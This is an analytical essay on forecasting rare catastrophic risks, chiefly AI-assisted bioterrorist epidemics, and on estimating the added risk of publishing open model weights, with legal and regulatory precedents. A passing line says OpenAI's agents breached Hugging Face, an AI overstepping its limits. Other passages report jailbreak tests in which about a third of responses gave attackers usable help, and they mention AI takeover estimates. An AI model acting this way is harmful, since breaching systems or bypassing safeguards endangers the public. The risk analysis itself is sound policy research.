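The US Department of Defense asked JASON, a group of scientists that advises the government, whether scientific models could anticipate terrorist attacks with weapons of mass destruction. In *Rare Events* (2009), JASON reported that it had found no credible approach and considered it impossible to validate a model that predicts an event that has never happened. It added that terrorists, unlike earthquakes, adapt to the plans made to stop them. JASON also called it misguided to relax the usual scientific tests because the threat was urgent, as some people had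 proposed.

The group did identify one possible method, which resembles the one for asteroids. If small and large attacks have the same causes, researchers can count the small ones, work out how quickly attacks become rarer as the death toll rises, and extend the curve to large attacks. JASON did this with published data on 28,445 terrorist events between 1968 and 2006. The curve gave a 23% chance that at least one attack in that period would be as deadly as the one on New York on September 11, 2001, and about a 7% chance of another in the following decade. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (2012) later used a similar approach to make a forecast for the next decade.

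JASON then listed reasons not to trust its own 7%. The calculation assumed that attacks would remain as frequent as before. It also combined attacks with different weapons, although explosives and firearms follow different curves. Most seriously, the data can't reveal a kind of attack that is very deadly but hasn't happened yet. JASON's example was a nuclear weapon, but a contagious virus is an equally good example. Past attacks with poisons or anthrax killed only people exposed directly, so their death tolls are weak evidence about a disease that spreads from person to person.

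Researchers can test such extrapolation where they have plenty of data. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used sets of 100 to 1,000 questions to predict how often a language model would give certain harmful answers across a much larger set. The researchers made forecasts even when no question in the smaller set had crossed the threshold they were interested in, and then checked those forecasts. Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, developed ways to check forecasts of extreme outcomes, because existing methods suit them poorly, and applied these to European rainfall. Both studies show that forecasting beyond the usual range can work, but researchers can readily collect more model answers and rainfall records, whereas they have little or no data on events that have rarely or never happened.

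### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

The most common reply to these objections is that decisions about a risk depend on how probable people think it is, even if nobody states a probability. Karger points out that hearings and workshops on AI already assume that the risks are large enough to matter, usually without anyone saying how large. Tetlock and colleagues similarly argue against Taleb's precautionary approach that a government can't prepare for every disaster somebody describes, so it has to judge which ones are likely enough to be worth spending money on.

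Suppose a precaution costs $1 billion a year and would halve the risk of an epidemic that does $1 trillion in damage. It pays for itself if

0.5 × p × $1 trillion > $1 billion

where p is the yearly probability of the epidemic. The break-even point is 0.2%. An official who accepts these figures, cares only about expected damage and rejects the precaution is acting as if the risk were below 0.2%, even if she has never written the number down.

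This reply is right about decisions, but it doesn't show that a panel's 0.3% is better than the official's unstated guess. Hickman (2024) answers Narayanan and Kapoor more directly in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman, who works for Metaculus, argues that probabilities for rare events can be useful for policy, and that stated probabilities make it possible to hold people accountable for their forecasts about AI progress. Forecasts about progress can be checked within a few years, but checking a forecast of a 0.3% yearly risk would take centuries.

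Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019) respond to the worry about unique events by arguing that every event is unique in some way and showing that better methods can still improve forecasts of one-off political events. Their evidence comes from geopolitics, where comparable cases, such as elections and treaty negotiations, are much easier to find than they are for man-made epidemics.

### Tests that give an answer sooner

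One remedy is to practice on small probabilities that are already known. For example, Karger asked the host of the interview to estimate the chance that a person in the United States will die from a bee or wasp sting. The host guessed less than 1 in a million, then changed the answer to 1 in 70,000 after hearing that the chance for lightning is about 1 in 300,000. Karger said the true figure was around 1 in 50,000, so the error shrank from a factor of at least 20 to a factor of about 1.4. The lightning figure raised the host's estimate, so comparisons don't always lower estimates.

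One guess is weak evidence, and the institute was running a larger experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, on forecasts of low and moderate probabilities. Early results from a few hundred people suggested that some ways of asking produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger wasn't sure this would hold up. Such experiments can test whether people understand the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million, but not whether they are right about bioterrorism, because the questions are about risks like lightning and stings, where death records supply the true answers. Karger suggests moving on to progressively harder questions, such as the chance of dying from lightning 50 years from now, when technology may have changed the base rate.

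Near-term indicators are closer to the subject. Tetlock and colleagues ask what a prudent US president would have done in the fall of 2019 if warning signs had raised the probability of a pandemic in 2020 from 1% to 10%. They also ask whether a president would have been more likely to act if the briefers had a good forecasting record. Comparable indicators for man-made epidemics might include the results of laboratory trials and the number of plots that police uncover. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this kind of forecasting too. They think a good record on AI milestones is evidence about future milestones, as long as the question is clear and the milestone matters outside a test.

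These questions test the forecaster's view of the indicator, but not of how it relates to an epidemic. If two people correctly predict that 10% of novices will succeed in a trial, they get the same score, even if one thinks this implies a yearly epidemic risk of 0.1% and the other 1%. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, acknowledge that good proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find. The AI skeptics and concerned specialists had the same problem, since even their best short-term questions were expected to close little of the gap between them.

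JASON recommended testing smaller, well-defined pieces of a problem, and some of the factors in Righetti's model are pieces of this kind. Laboratory trials can measure one factor, and better records of attempted attacks could improve the estimate of another. However, an error in any unmeasured factor still carries through to the final risk estimate.

### Ranges, confidence and rankings

Another remedy is to rely less on single probabilities. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, recommends that policymakers also use other tools to express uncertainty. Rowe and Beard suggest ranking the methods used to estimate existential risk and adding measures of confidence, so that a number based on asteroid counts doesn't look equivalent to one based on a survey.

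A range is useful when both of its ends lead to the same decision. Righetti's 90% range for the baseline risk is 0.02% to 1.4% a year, so halving the risk of a $1 trillion epidemic would be worth between $100 million and $7 billion a year. Anywhere in that range, a $50 million precaution is worthwhile and a $10 billion one is not, but whether the $1 billion precaution is worthwhile depends on where in the range the true risk lies. The range can also be wrong, and nobody can check whether it contains the true yearly risk, because that risk is never observed.

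*Non-probabilistic odds and forecasting with imperfect models* proposes a similar approach using betting odds. Suppose a bookmaker must accept bets both for and against an epidemic next year, but can't decide whether the risk is 0.3% or 1.5%. To be safe, she sets odds that imply a 1.5% chance of an epidemic and a 99.7% chance of none. These add up to 101.2%, and the extra 1.2 points reflect how little she trusts her model. The method lets her express that distrust in the odds, but she still has to judge how large it should be.

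Comparisons between risks may depend less on how a question is asked than the individual estimates do. In the public survey, the median for extinction from any cause was 2.5 times the median for extinction caused by AI. After the format changed, both medians fell by a factor of more than half a million, but the median for any cause was still twice the one for AI. If the wording of a question raises or lowers all of a person's answers by a similar factor, the ratios between them change little. This evidence comes from only one pair of questions, and the order of the two medians was predictable because extinction from any cause includes extinction caused by AI.

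If the same holds for epidemics, the fivefold rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may be more reliable than either percentage. But that rise adds at least 1,200 expected deaths a year, while a fivefold rise from 0.0003% to 0.0015% could add as few as one.

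## From language-model risk to the risk of releasing weights

The expert forecast of a 1.5% yearly risk if AI passes a virology test covers both open and closed models. To turn it into an estimate of the risk from publishing weights, an analyst needs five more quantities, only the first of which is well measured: how far open models trail closed ones, how soon an equally capable open model would appear anyway, how well the safeguards on closed models hold, how many capable and malicious people would switch to an open model, and how much open models help defenders.

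### Adding up the years

Published weights stay public, so the marginal risk of a release is a sum over years:

marginal risk = Σₜ [Pₜ(harm | release) − Pₜ(harm | no release)]

where Pₜ is the probability of the harm in year t. When the probabilities are small, the sum is roughly the chance that the release causes an epidemic that would not otherwise have happened.

A release may raise risk only temporarily, even though it is permanent. Once somebody else publishes an equally capable model, attackers have the same help whether or not the first model was released, so later years add nothing to the total risk caused by its release.

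The 2025 survey allows a rough illustration. Closed weights, jailbreak protections and DNA screening together lowered the median expert's forecast by 0.85 percentage points a year, and the Forecasting Research Institute gave no separate figure for the measures that apply to models. Suppose that closed weights account for a share f of the reduction, and that the release brings an equal open model forward by L years. Then

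marginal risk ≈ 0.85 × f × L

| Share due to closed weights | L = 0.25 years | L = 0.5 years | L = 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.3 | 0.06 points | 0.13 points | 0.51 points |
| f = 0.8 | 0.17 points | 0.34 points | 1.36 points |

If a release raised the risk of an epidemic by 0.13 percentage points, about one release in 780 would cause an extra epidemic. At 1.36 points, about one in 74 would. With the survey's minimum of 100,000 deaths per epidemic, the expected deaths per release are about 130 and 1,360, respectively. With the average of 2.5 million deaths from Righetti's risk model, they are about 3,200 and 34,000.

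These results depend on strong assumptions. The 0.85 points come from a scenario in which AI has already enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. If a model has a one-in-five chance of being that capable, every number in the table falls to a fifth of its value. The formula treats a difference between conditional forecasts as an effect of the measures, applies a forecast for 2028 to other years, and leaves out any help that open models give defenders. It also assumes that the two worlds are the same after L years, which would be wrong if an early attack inspired imitators or if rivals used the published weights to build stronger open models sooner.

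### How far open models trail closed ones

Analysts usually measure the gap between open and closed models by taking an open model's score and finding when a closed model first reached it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The best open model on December 3, 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It was 64 days behind when its weights were released on November 4, and the lag grew by a day each day after that because no better open model appeared. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind in 2025, so the gap has varied without clearly closing.

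Other estimates use different tests. The research group Epoch AI has its own index of general capability, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* applies a version of it to hacking. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports its own tests in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

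| What the test covers | Date in 2026 | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| General capability, best open model | December | 93 days | Raschka |
| General capability, best US open model | December | 177 days | Raschka |
| Hacking | October | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Length of tasks | September | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking | July | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| General capability, average since January | May | 4 months | Epoch AI |

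The size of the gap depends on the choice of test as much as on the date. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds a gap of 4 to 6 months on those with public questions, but 8 to 10 months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. The gap on private questions is probably the better guide to misuse, since an attacker's problems won't be on a public benchmark.

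None of these estimates is specific to biology, and AISI warns against applying its cyber results to other capabilities. An analyst who uses a four-month gap for virology assumes that open models trail by about as much there as in other fields.

Forecasts of the gap have at least been easy to score. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* extended a trend and projected, half in jest, that the gap would reach zero on December 3, 2026. On that day, Raschka measured a gap of 93 days, using a different index from the same testing company. Dborin had also found a flat trend of just under five months across 18 separate benchmarks, which turned out to be the better predictor.

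### How soon an equal open model would appear anyway

The gap equals L only when the company with the best closed model publishes its weights. If it did so today, an equally good open model would otherwise have arrived about one gap later, perhaps three to seven months. For a company that is already behind the frontier, L depends on when the next open developer would publish an equally good model. If two companies are about to publish equally good models in the same week, L is almost zero for either of them, even if closed models are a year ahead.

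Twenty-nine days after its release, Kimi K3.1 Pro still led all open models, with a score of 337 against 323 for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model. If its release did not change rivals' plans, L was at least 29 days for general capability. Nobody can observe an upper limit until a second developer catches up.

L also depends on whose decision is being assessed. Suppose that five developers have equally capable models and would release the weights a month apart, and that nobody else could match them for two years. With f = 0.3, the first release adds about 0.02 points, because another would have followed a month later, and the later releases add nothing. If all five withheld their weights for those two years, the risk would be 0.51 points lower. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own release hardly matters. But a regulator who added up the five separate assessments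 would get only about 0.02 points, and so would miss most of the effect of a rule that bound all five.

### Safeguards and switching

An open release adds little risk if attackers can already get the same help from a closed model. Let s be the share of would-be attackers whom safeguards on closed models stop, and w the share of those people who would switch to an open model and manage to use it. In the survey's scenario, AI help adds 0.95 points to the yearly risk when nothing stands in the way. If risk is proportional to the number of people who get help, an open model adds

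0.95 × s × w

points a year. With s = 0.9 and w = 0.5, that is 0.43 points, equivalent to an f of about 0.5. If the safeguards stop only 30% of attackers, it is 0.14 points, equivalent to an f of about 0.17. Better safeguards on closed models therefore lower the total risk but raise the share of it that an open release would cause.

Evidence on s is patchy. Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026) describes a benchmark from the organization Tech Against Terrorism, which sent almost 2,500 prompts to 27 leading models. About a third of the responses would have given an attacker usable help, and open models without their safety controls complied with nearly every request. This suggests that many safeguards are unreliable, but it doesn't imply that s is two-thirds, because the prompts covered terrorism in general and each was a single attempt.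 A determined person would try again, though a company might notice and close the account.

There is even less evidence on w. Someone who wants to avoid monitoring has to run the model privately, and the largest open models need far more computing power than a home computer has. Kimi K3, for example, has 2.8 trillion parameters. A company that hosts such a model for customers could monitor them much as a closed developer does. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the frontier within a year, so an attacker willing to wait may not need a hosting company or much money.

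### What open models add to defense

Open models also help people trying to prevent harm, and the formula should subtract whatever risk they remove. When OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, which hosts open models, Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks such systems can fend off millions more attacks. Papadatos, of SaferAI, considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders, and a hospital can't change tactics within a week as a ransomware gang can.

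The benefit of open models to defenders should also be measured against closed models. If a defender could have done the same work with a closed model, the open one added only convenience, privacy or a lower price. The benefit is larger when a closed model would refuse the task or when researchers need access to the weights. AISI uses open weights for some of its safety research.

While a capability exists only in closed models, defenders can also use it to find weaknesses before attackers have unrestricted access. A delay of a few months may be enough to repair software, but it is probably too short to pass a law on DNA screening or stockpile protective equipment, so it offers much less protection against an epidemic.

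### Forecasts that ask about open models

*When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025) gives one of the few direct estimates, and it is a single researcher's. It estimates that openly releasing the weights of models that can significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would kill about 100,000 people a year in expectation. This is compared with a world in which nobody releases such weights and closed models have good safeguards, so the estimate covers open release as a whole rather than one developer's decision. If this estimate is right, a release that made such models available six months earlier would cause about 50,000 deaths.

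Greenblatt put the added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19 at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year, and the toll of COVID-19 at around 30 million deaths. Those figures imply about 30,000 expected deaths a year. An estimate of 100,000 would require either an increase of about 0.33 points or a much higher average toll, which is possible because a few extreme pandemics could dominate the average. The estimate depends heavily on how many people with even slight competence want to cause a pandemic, and Greenblatt calls it quite uncertain. One commenter thought 0.1 points was too low, while another pointed out that terrorists rarely choose the most damaging methods.

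Despite this toll, Greenblatt thought that publishing such models was probably beneficial on balance. Greenblatt put the chance of AI taking over from humans at roughly 30% and expected open weights to reduce it by helping outside safety researchers and making the public more aware of AI. A commenter replied that safety researchers had barely used the largest open models and mostly worked with small ones, so releasing only small models would preserve much of the benefit at less risk. Greenblatt would oppose releasing models that can substantially speed up AI research or copy themselves and survive without human help. People who accept the estimate of 100,000 deaths could therefore still disagree about release.

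The Belfer Center's pre-mortem makes nine falsifiable predictions about the first major AI-enabled terrorist attack. Pazzanese (2026) interviewed Stephen Casper, who co-wrote the pre-mortem, in *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model or a closed model with poor safeguards. An attack counts as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, so it could be far smaller than an epidemic.

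This prediction is testable, but it combines the two cases that a release decision has to separate. Even a forecast about open models alone would not show how many attacks their release would cause. If eight out of ten attackers used an open model, but six of those eight would otherwise have succeeded with a poorly guarded closed one, open models would have caused only two of the eight attacks.

Financial markets offer another kind of forecast. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that yields on long-term government bonds moved differently after open and closed releases. The change after closed releases was statistically clear, while the range for open releases included zero. Investors' expectations about inflation rose after open releases and fell after closed ones. Bond prices reflect growth, inflation and much else, so nobody can infer the probability of an epidemic from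 them. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) makes explicit predictions about the adoption and capability of open models, but not about harm.

No published survey or tournament appears to have asked a panel to estimate the risk of an epidemic with and without the release of a model's weights.

### Hacking, where more can be tested

Researchers can test hacking skill directly because they can build a computer network for a model to attack without hurting anyone. One of AISI's simulated attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, got about as far as a closed model released less than seven months earlier. On shorter tasks it matched closed models from four months earlier. The simulated networks had no active defenders, so a model that succeeds there might still fail against a well-protected company.

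Testers can also evaluate a model before its weights are public, when the result can still affect the decision. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, before the end-of-month date Moonshot had announced for the weights. Shen (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top US models. By Raschka's general measure, Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind at release, so an analyst who relied on that gap would have greatly overestimated its hacking skill.

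Moonshot measured its next model's ability to write working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) and reduced it before publishing the weights. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that nobody outside the company could check its figures until it released the weights. A careful assessment would also test how much of the ability returns when someone retrains the model.

Tests can also show what an attack would cost. Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users received the fixes, at roughly $1,000 per exploit. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, the closed Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and the open DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28. Lower prices are part of what a release adds, and measuring the gap between open and closed models in months leaves them out.

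These tests still don't measure how many criminals would switch to an open model. Investigators can look for changes in the number, cost or methods of cyberattacks after a release, but it is hard to establish whether the release caused them because other things change at the same time.

### Questions that would isolate the release

A forecasting organizer could ask about most of the missing quantities separately. To estimate how soon an equal open model would appear anyway, the question might be:

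> After the first open-weight model scores at least 60% on an unpublished virology test run by a named government institute, how many days will pass before another developer publishes the weights of a model that also scores at least 60% and is not built from the first?

This question would probably resolve within a few years. The answer would measure L imperfectly, because the first release might prompt rivals to hurry or hold back, but it would measure L far more closely than the gap between open and closed models does.

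A question about switching needs evidence from real cases:

> Of the people convicted between 2027 and 2030 of preparing a biological attack with help from an AI model, how many used an open-weight model after a closed model had refused to help them?

The organizer would have to specify which countries and court records to include and what happens if there are no convictions. Even then, the count would probably be too low. Closed developers keep logs that can lead police to a suspect, but people who run open models privately leave no such logs with the developer.

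The effect of the release itself requires a pair of forecasts:

> A developer has finished a model that meets a stated virology threshold. It will toss a coin on March 1, 2027 to decide whether to publish the weights that day or keep the model closed, with stated safeguards, for two years. For each outcome, what is the probability of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people before March 1, 2029?

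Because a coin flip decides whether to release the weights, the two worlds are identical until the flip, and the difference between a forecaster's two answers is their estimate of what the release adds over two years. That estimate already accounts for rival models, imperfect safeguards, switching and defense. The coin flip can be hypothetical, and should be if the model is dangerous. Nobody will be able to score the pair of forecasts against outcomes, so the organizer would have to judge them by reciprocal scoring and by the forecasters' records on the other questions.

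## Whether forecasts can meet a standard of proof for policy

Suppose an organizer put the coin-toss question to a good panel, and the median forecaster thought publishing the weights would add 0.2 percentage points to the risk of an epidemic over two years. The developer, a regulator and a judge could all accept that figure and still disagree about whether it is enough to stop the release, because that depends on who has to prove their case and how strong the proof has to be.

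### Who has to prove what

The side with the *burden of proof* must supply the evidence or lose. The *standard of proof* is how strong that evidence must be. US law places the burden on different sides for drugs and dietary supplements. Before selling a new drug, a company must show the Food and Drug Administration that the drug is safe and effective. A company can usually sell a dietary supplement without approval, and the agency has to prove that the product is unsafe to get it off the market.

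Who bears the burden of proof matters most when the evidence is weak. In Active Site's laboratory trial, the 95% interval for the effect of language models on novices' success ran from −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points. A rule might restrict any model that raises success by at least five points. Neither a regulator trying to prove such a gain with 95% confidence nor a developer trying to rule it out could succeed, because the interval includes values on both sides of five. The model would therefore be unrestricted if the regulator bore the burden and restricted if the developer did.

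Changing the standard can also reverse the result. If the developer only had to show that a five-point gain was less likely than not, it would easily meet that standard, because the trial's best estimate was a loss of 1.4 points.

### What courts and agencies ask for

In most US civil lawsuits, the person suing has to prove their case by a *preponderance of the evidence*, meaning it is more likely true than not. Suppose an epidemic happened and victims sued AI developers with only the 2025 survey as evidence. If AI had raised the yearly risk from 0.3% to 1.5%, then four-fifths of such epidemics (1.2/1.5), well over half, would not have happened without it. Some courts reason this way about toxic chemicals and look for studies in which exposure at least doubles the risk of a disease. But if one company's release accounted for a tenth of the increase, it would have caused only 8% of the epidemics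 (0.12/1.5), and a suit against that company would fail unless the victims had more specific evidence, such as the attacker's computer.

In court, a judge would first have to admit the forecast as evidence. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side that calls an expert must show that the testimony more likely than not rests on sufficient facts and reliable methods. In *Daubert* (1993), the Supreme Court listed questions a judge may ask, including whether anyone has tested the method and how often it is wrong. Researchers have measured superforecasters' error rate on ordinary political questions, but not on man-made epidemics. A judge might let a virologist testify about how hard the laboratory work is, but exclude the same virologist's estimate of how many people want to cause an epidemic.

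Rule 702 doesn't bind agencies writing regulations. A court reviewing a challenged regulation usually asks whether *substantial evidence* supports the agency's findings or whether the decision was *arbitrary and capricious*, depending on the statute. Substantial evidence is as much as a reasonable person might accept as adequate, which is less than a preponderance, so a court can uphold a finding it would not have made itself. Under the arbitrary and capricious test, an agency must consider the important factors and explain how the facts led to its choice. Courts give agencies the most leeway on predictions at the edge of science. In 1983 the Supreme Court let the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assume, when licensing reactors, that permanently stored waste would not escape into the environment, partly because the commission had openly considered the uncertainty.

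None of these standards requires the harm itself to be likely. In a 1980 case about benzene in workplaces, the Supreme Court's leading opinion required the safety agency to show that a significant risk was more likely than not to exist. It gave a one-in-a-thousand chance of death as an example of a risk that a reasonable person might well consider significant. Only the statement about the risk has to be more likely than not to be true. If the results of Righetti's risk model are roughly lognormal, there is about a 62% chance that the yearly baseline risk of an epidemic exceeds 0.1%, and about a 41% chance that it exceeds 0.2%. Someone who relied on the model could therefore prove by a preponderance that the risk exceeds 0.1%, but not that it exceeds 0.2%.

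The benzene example concerned the risk to one person, which is a poor measure for epidemics. An extra 1,200 expected deaths a year among eight billion people is an annual risk of about one in 6.7 million per person. That is below almost any threshold for personal risk, even though the epidemic in question would kill at least 100,000 people.

Legislatures face the weakest test, because a court normally upholds an economic law if it can imagine a rational reason for it, even when the legislature collected no data. A law against publishing model weights might face a stricter test, because some courts have treated computer code as speech, though courts have not settled whether weights qualify. Under that test, the government would have to show that the harm is real and that the law would reduce it.

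A company does not have to meet a legal standard of proof before making a decision about its own model, beyond whatever safety laws require. It can set its own standard and change it later.

### Reactor accidents

Regulators have relied on expert judgment about rare disasters before. In *Final Reports of the NUREG-1150 Review Committees*, Taylor (1990) passed on to the heads of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission a history of how the 1975 reactor study that popularized this kind of risk analysis was received. A review group had found the study's method basically sound but its stated uncertainty probably too small. The commission then in effect rejected the study and told its staff not to use the method in regulation. The policy changed after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which was of the type the study had rated most probable for a similar reactor. Sweden and Germany had accepted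 such studies sooner and changed their plant designs in response.

The commission's next large study, NUREG-1150, covered five US plants. *Use of expert judgment in NUREG-1150* reports that experts were consulted on the issues expected to contribute most to the risk. The study also drew on years of operating records, experiments and detailed computer models of how an accident would unfold. The commission wanted the results to help carry out its policy on severe accidents, and plant owners could use them to look for weaknesses in their own plants.

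Taylor (1991), in *Final Version of NUREG-1150, Volume 3*, reports that a nine-member review committee called the disciplined use of expert opinion an important advance. The committee was not entirely independent, since it included Norman Rasmussen, who had directed the 1975 study. It still had reservations about probabilities that rested mainly on expert judgment, especially where the experts disagreed, and it urged caution in comparing the results with the commission's numerical safety goals. A separate advisory committee said that only people who thoroughly understood the limits of NUREG-1150 should use its numbers. It also complained that the staff drew almost no general conclusions from work that had taken nearly five years and $17 million.

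The staff asked experts how a reactor vessel might fail, but they left sabotage out of the study because they considered the frequency of attacks highly uncertain and thought the threat might change too much over time for an estimate to be meaningful. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission still uses elicitation, and its recent guidance describes the results as an input to decisions.

### Deaths from fine particles

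The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) consulted experts on a question with far more data, the effect of fine particles on deaths. These particles are less than 2.5 micrometers across, come from sources such as engines and power plants, and shorten lives. The reduction in deaths often makes up most of the benefit that the agency claims for an air pollution rule, so an error in that estimate can change how the rule's benefits compare with its costs.

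In 2002 a National Academies panel questioned EPA's practice of basing its uncertainty estimates only on the confidence intervals in published studies. Such an interval covers chance variation in one study but not, for example, the possibility that another pollutant caused some of the deaths. EPA had experts weigh different kinds of studies together and estimate how much mortality would fall if people breathed fewer particles. It ran a pilot with five experts in 2003 and 2004 and began a larger study with 12 in late 2004 (EPA 2020).

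The EPA planned to use the expert judgments from the pilot in *regulatory impact analyses*, which compare a rule's benefits with its costs, but not in its review, then under way, of how clean the air must be (EPA, 2020). It therefore based the air standard on the health studies. The law separates the two uses because the agency may not consider cost when it sets the main health standard for air.

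*Peer Review of Expert Elicitation* (Mansfield and Patil, 2006) compiled comments on the larger study from six outside reviewers, including M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University, who has run many elicitations. The agency then published the experts' results alongside estimates taken directly from the health studies. The estimated yearly benefits of its 2006 air standard ran from roughly $9 billion to $75 billion, depending largely on which expert one believed, while the estimated cost was about $5 billion. Although the experts disagreed a great deal, the benefits exceeded the cost even at the low end of the range.

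### Bioterrorism

The precedent most similar to forecasts about open models was the least successful. A 2004 presidential directive told the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to assess biological threats every two years, to help the government decide which defenses to pay for. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) describes the first assessment, from 2006, which ranked 28 pathogens by risk. Dozens of experts on biological weapons gave probabilities for each step of an attack, such as the terrorists' choice of target and pathogen. Computer models then estimated the casualties. Unlike the air pollution experts, these experts had very few past cases to draw on.

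At the department's request, a National Academies committee chaired by Parnell reviewed the work. Its report, the National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008), concluded that nobody should base decisions on the assessment until the department had corrected the assessment's faults. It lists mathematical mistakes, needlessly complicated probability models and far more detail than the data could support.

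The National Academies committee's main objection was that the assessment treated terrorists' choices as random events, like storms or equipment failures, even though terrorists respond to defenses. *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment* recommends models in which attackers see what the defender has done and then pick the most damaging option left.

Suppose experts think there is a 70% chance that an attacker will choose pathogen A, which would kill 100 people, and a 30% chance of pathogen B, which would kill 80. The expected toll is 94. The government then buys a vaccine that makes A harmless. If the probabilities stay fixed, the expected toll falls to 24, so the vaccine appears to save 70 lives. But if the attacker switches to B, the toll is 80 and the vaccine saves only 14. A ban on one open model can likewise prevent less harm than forecast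 if attackers can switch to another.

DHS (2008) disputed the committee's criticism, pointing out that the committee had called the method adequate but incomplete in an interim report a year earlier. The department found only one real mathematical error, which had not affected the results, and cited other risk analysts who thought assigning probabilities to terrorists' choices was reasonable or at least debatable. A simpler analysis the department ran in parallel confirmed 75% to 80% of the priorities. The department also objected that the committee's alternative assumed terrorists could work out which attack would do the most damage, when the government sometimes couldn't do so with its own models.

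Both sides had a point. As one committee member acknowledged, an intelligence analyst can take terrorists' goals into account when giving a probability. But that probability applies to attackers who face today's defenses, so the analyst has to give a new one when the defenses change. The assessment may have ranked the pathogens reasonably well but been a poor guide to which defense to buy, even though helping with investment was part of the directive.

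### When elicitation is legitimate

In the 2014 paper *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, Morgan argues that elicitation should build on the best available research and be used only when that research leaves too much unknown for a decision that can't wait. Morgan rejects it as a cheap substitute for doing the research.

There is often too little time to run a laboratory trial before making a decision about open weights, since a new model may arrive before the trial is finished. But relying on forecasts of how much a model helps novices is hard to defend when a few million dollars would pay for measuring it.

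Experts must also be able to predict the outcome in question, which Morgan, in *Some Thoughts on Expert Elicitation*, distinguishes from knowing a lot about the subject. The more a question depends on what people will choose to do, rather than on natural science and well-tested models, the more reason there is to doubt that anyone can predict the answer. The experts in Morgan's studies mostly answered questions about natural systems, such as how much the climate would warm if carbon dioxide doubled.

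By that test, the estimates of laboratory success in Righetti's model are more trustworthy than the estimates of how many people will attempt an attack. The model multiplies the two to get its headline probability, so that probability is only as trustworthy as the weaker estimate.

Morgan usually prefers to show experts' individual answers instead of combining them. An official who followed this advice would see how widely forecasters disagree about the 2028 outbreak risk, which the median of 0.3% does not show.

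Morgan argues most firmly that probabilities need to be stated as numbers. When members of an EPA scientific advisory board put numbers on "likely", the lowest probability that each thought the word could cover varied by a factor of ten thousand. Proposed AI laws use phrases such as "unreasonable risk", which two conscientious officials could interpret just as differently. If an official gives even a rough numerical forecast, readers can at least see what the official means.

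### When the harm averted exceeds the cost

Economists would ask a different question from a court. A measure is justified when the harm it averts, weighted by probability, exceeds its cost:

r × p × D > C

where p is the yearly probability of the harm, r is the share of that risk the measure removes, D is the damage if the harm happens, and C is the yearly cost, including any benefits people give up.

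Suppose a measure would halve the risk of the $1 trillion epidemic in the earlier example. One forecaster puts that risk at 0.1% a year, and another puts it at 1%.

| Yearly cost of the measure | Harm averted if the risk is 0.1% | Harm averted if the risk is 1% | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $500 million | $5 billion | Both forecasters adopt it |
| $2 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | They make opposite choices |
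| $20 billion | $500 million | $5 billion | Both reject it |

The forecasters disagree about the measure only if it costs between $500 million and $5 billion. Even then, an official can decide by weighing the two forecasts. The $2 billion measure breaks even at a risk of 0.4%. If the official gives the 1% forecast a one-in-three chance of being right, and the 0.1% forecast the rest, the weighted average is 0.4% and the official should be indifferent. If the official gives the 1% forecast a higher chance than that, the official should favor the measure.

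*The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy, 2024) applied this kind of reasoning to forecasts from the 2022 tournament. Faster science makes people healthier and richer but may also bring engineered pandemics sooner. In Clancy's model, the benefits outweigh the harm as long as the new dangers kill less than about 0.15% of the population a year, or roughly 12 million people. The experts' forecasts implied 20 times as many deaths as the superforecasters' did, but both were well below that level, so the model favored faster science under either group's forecasts.

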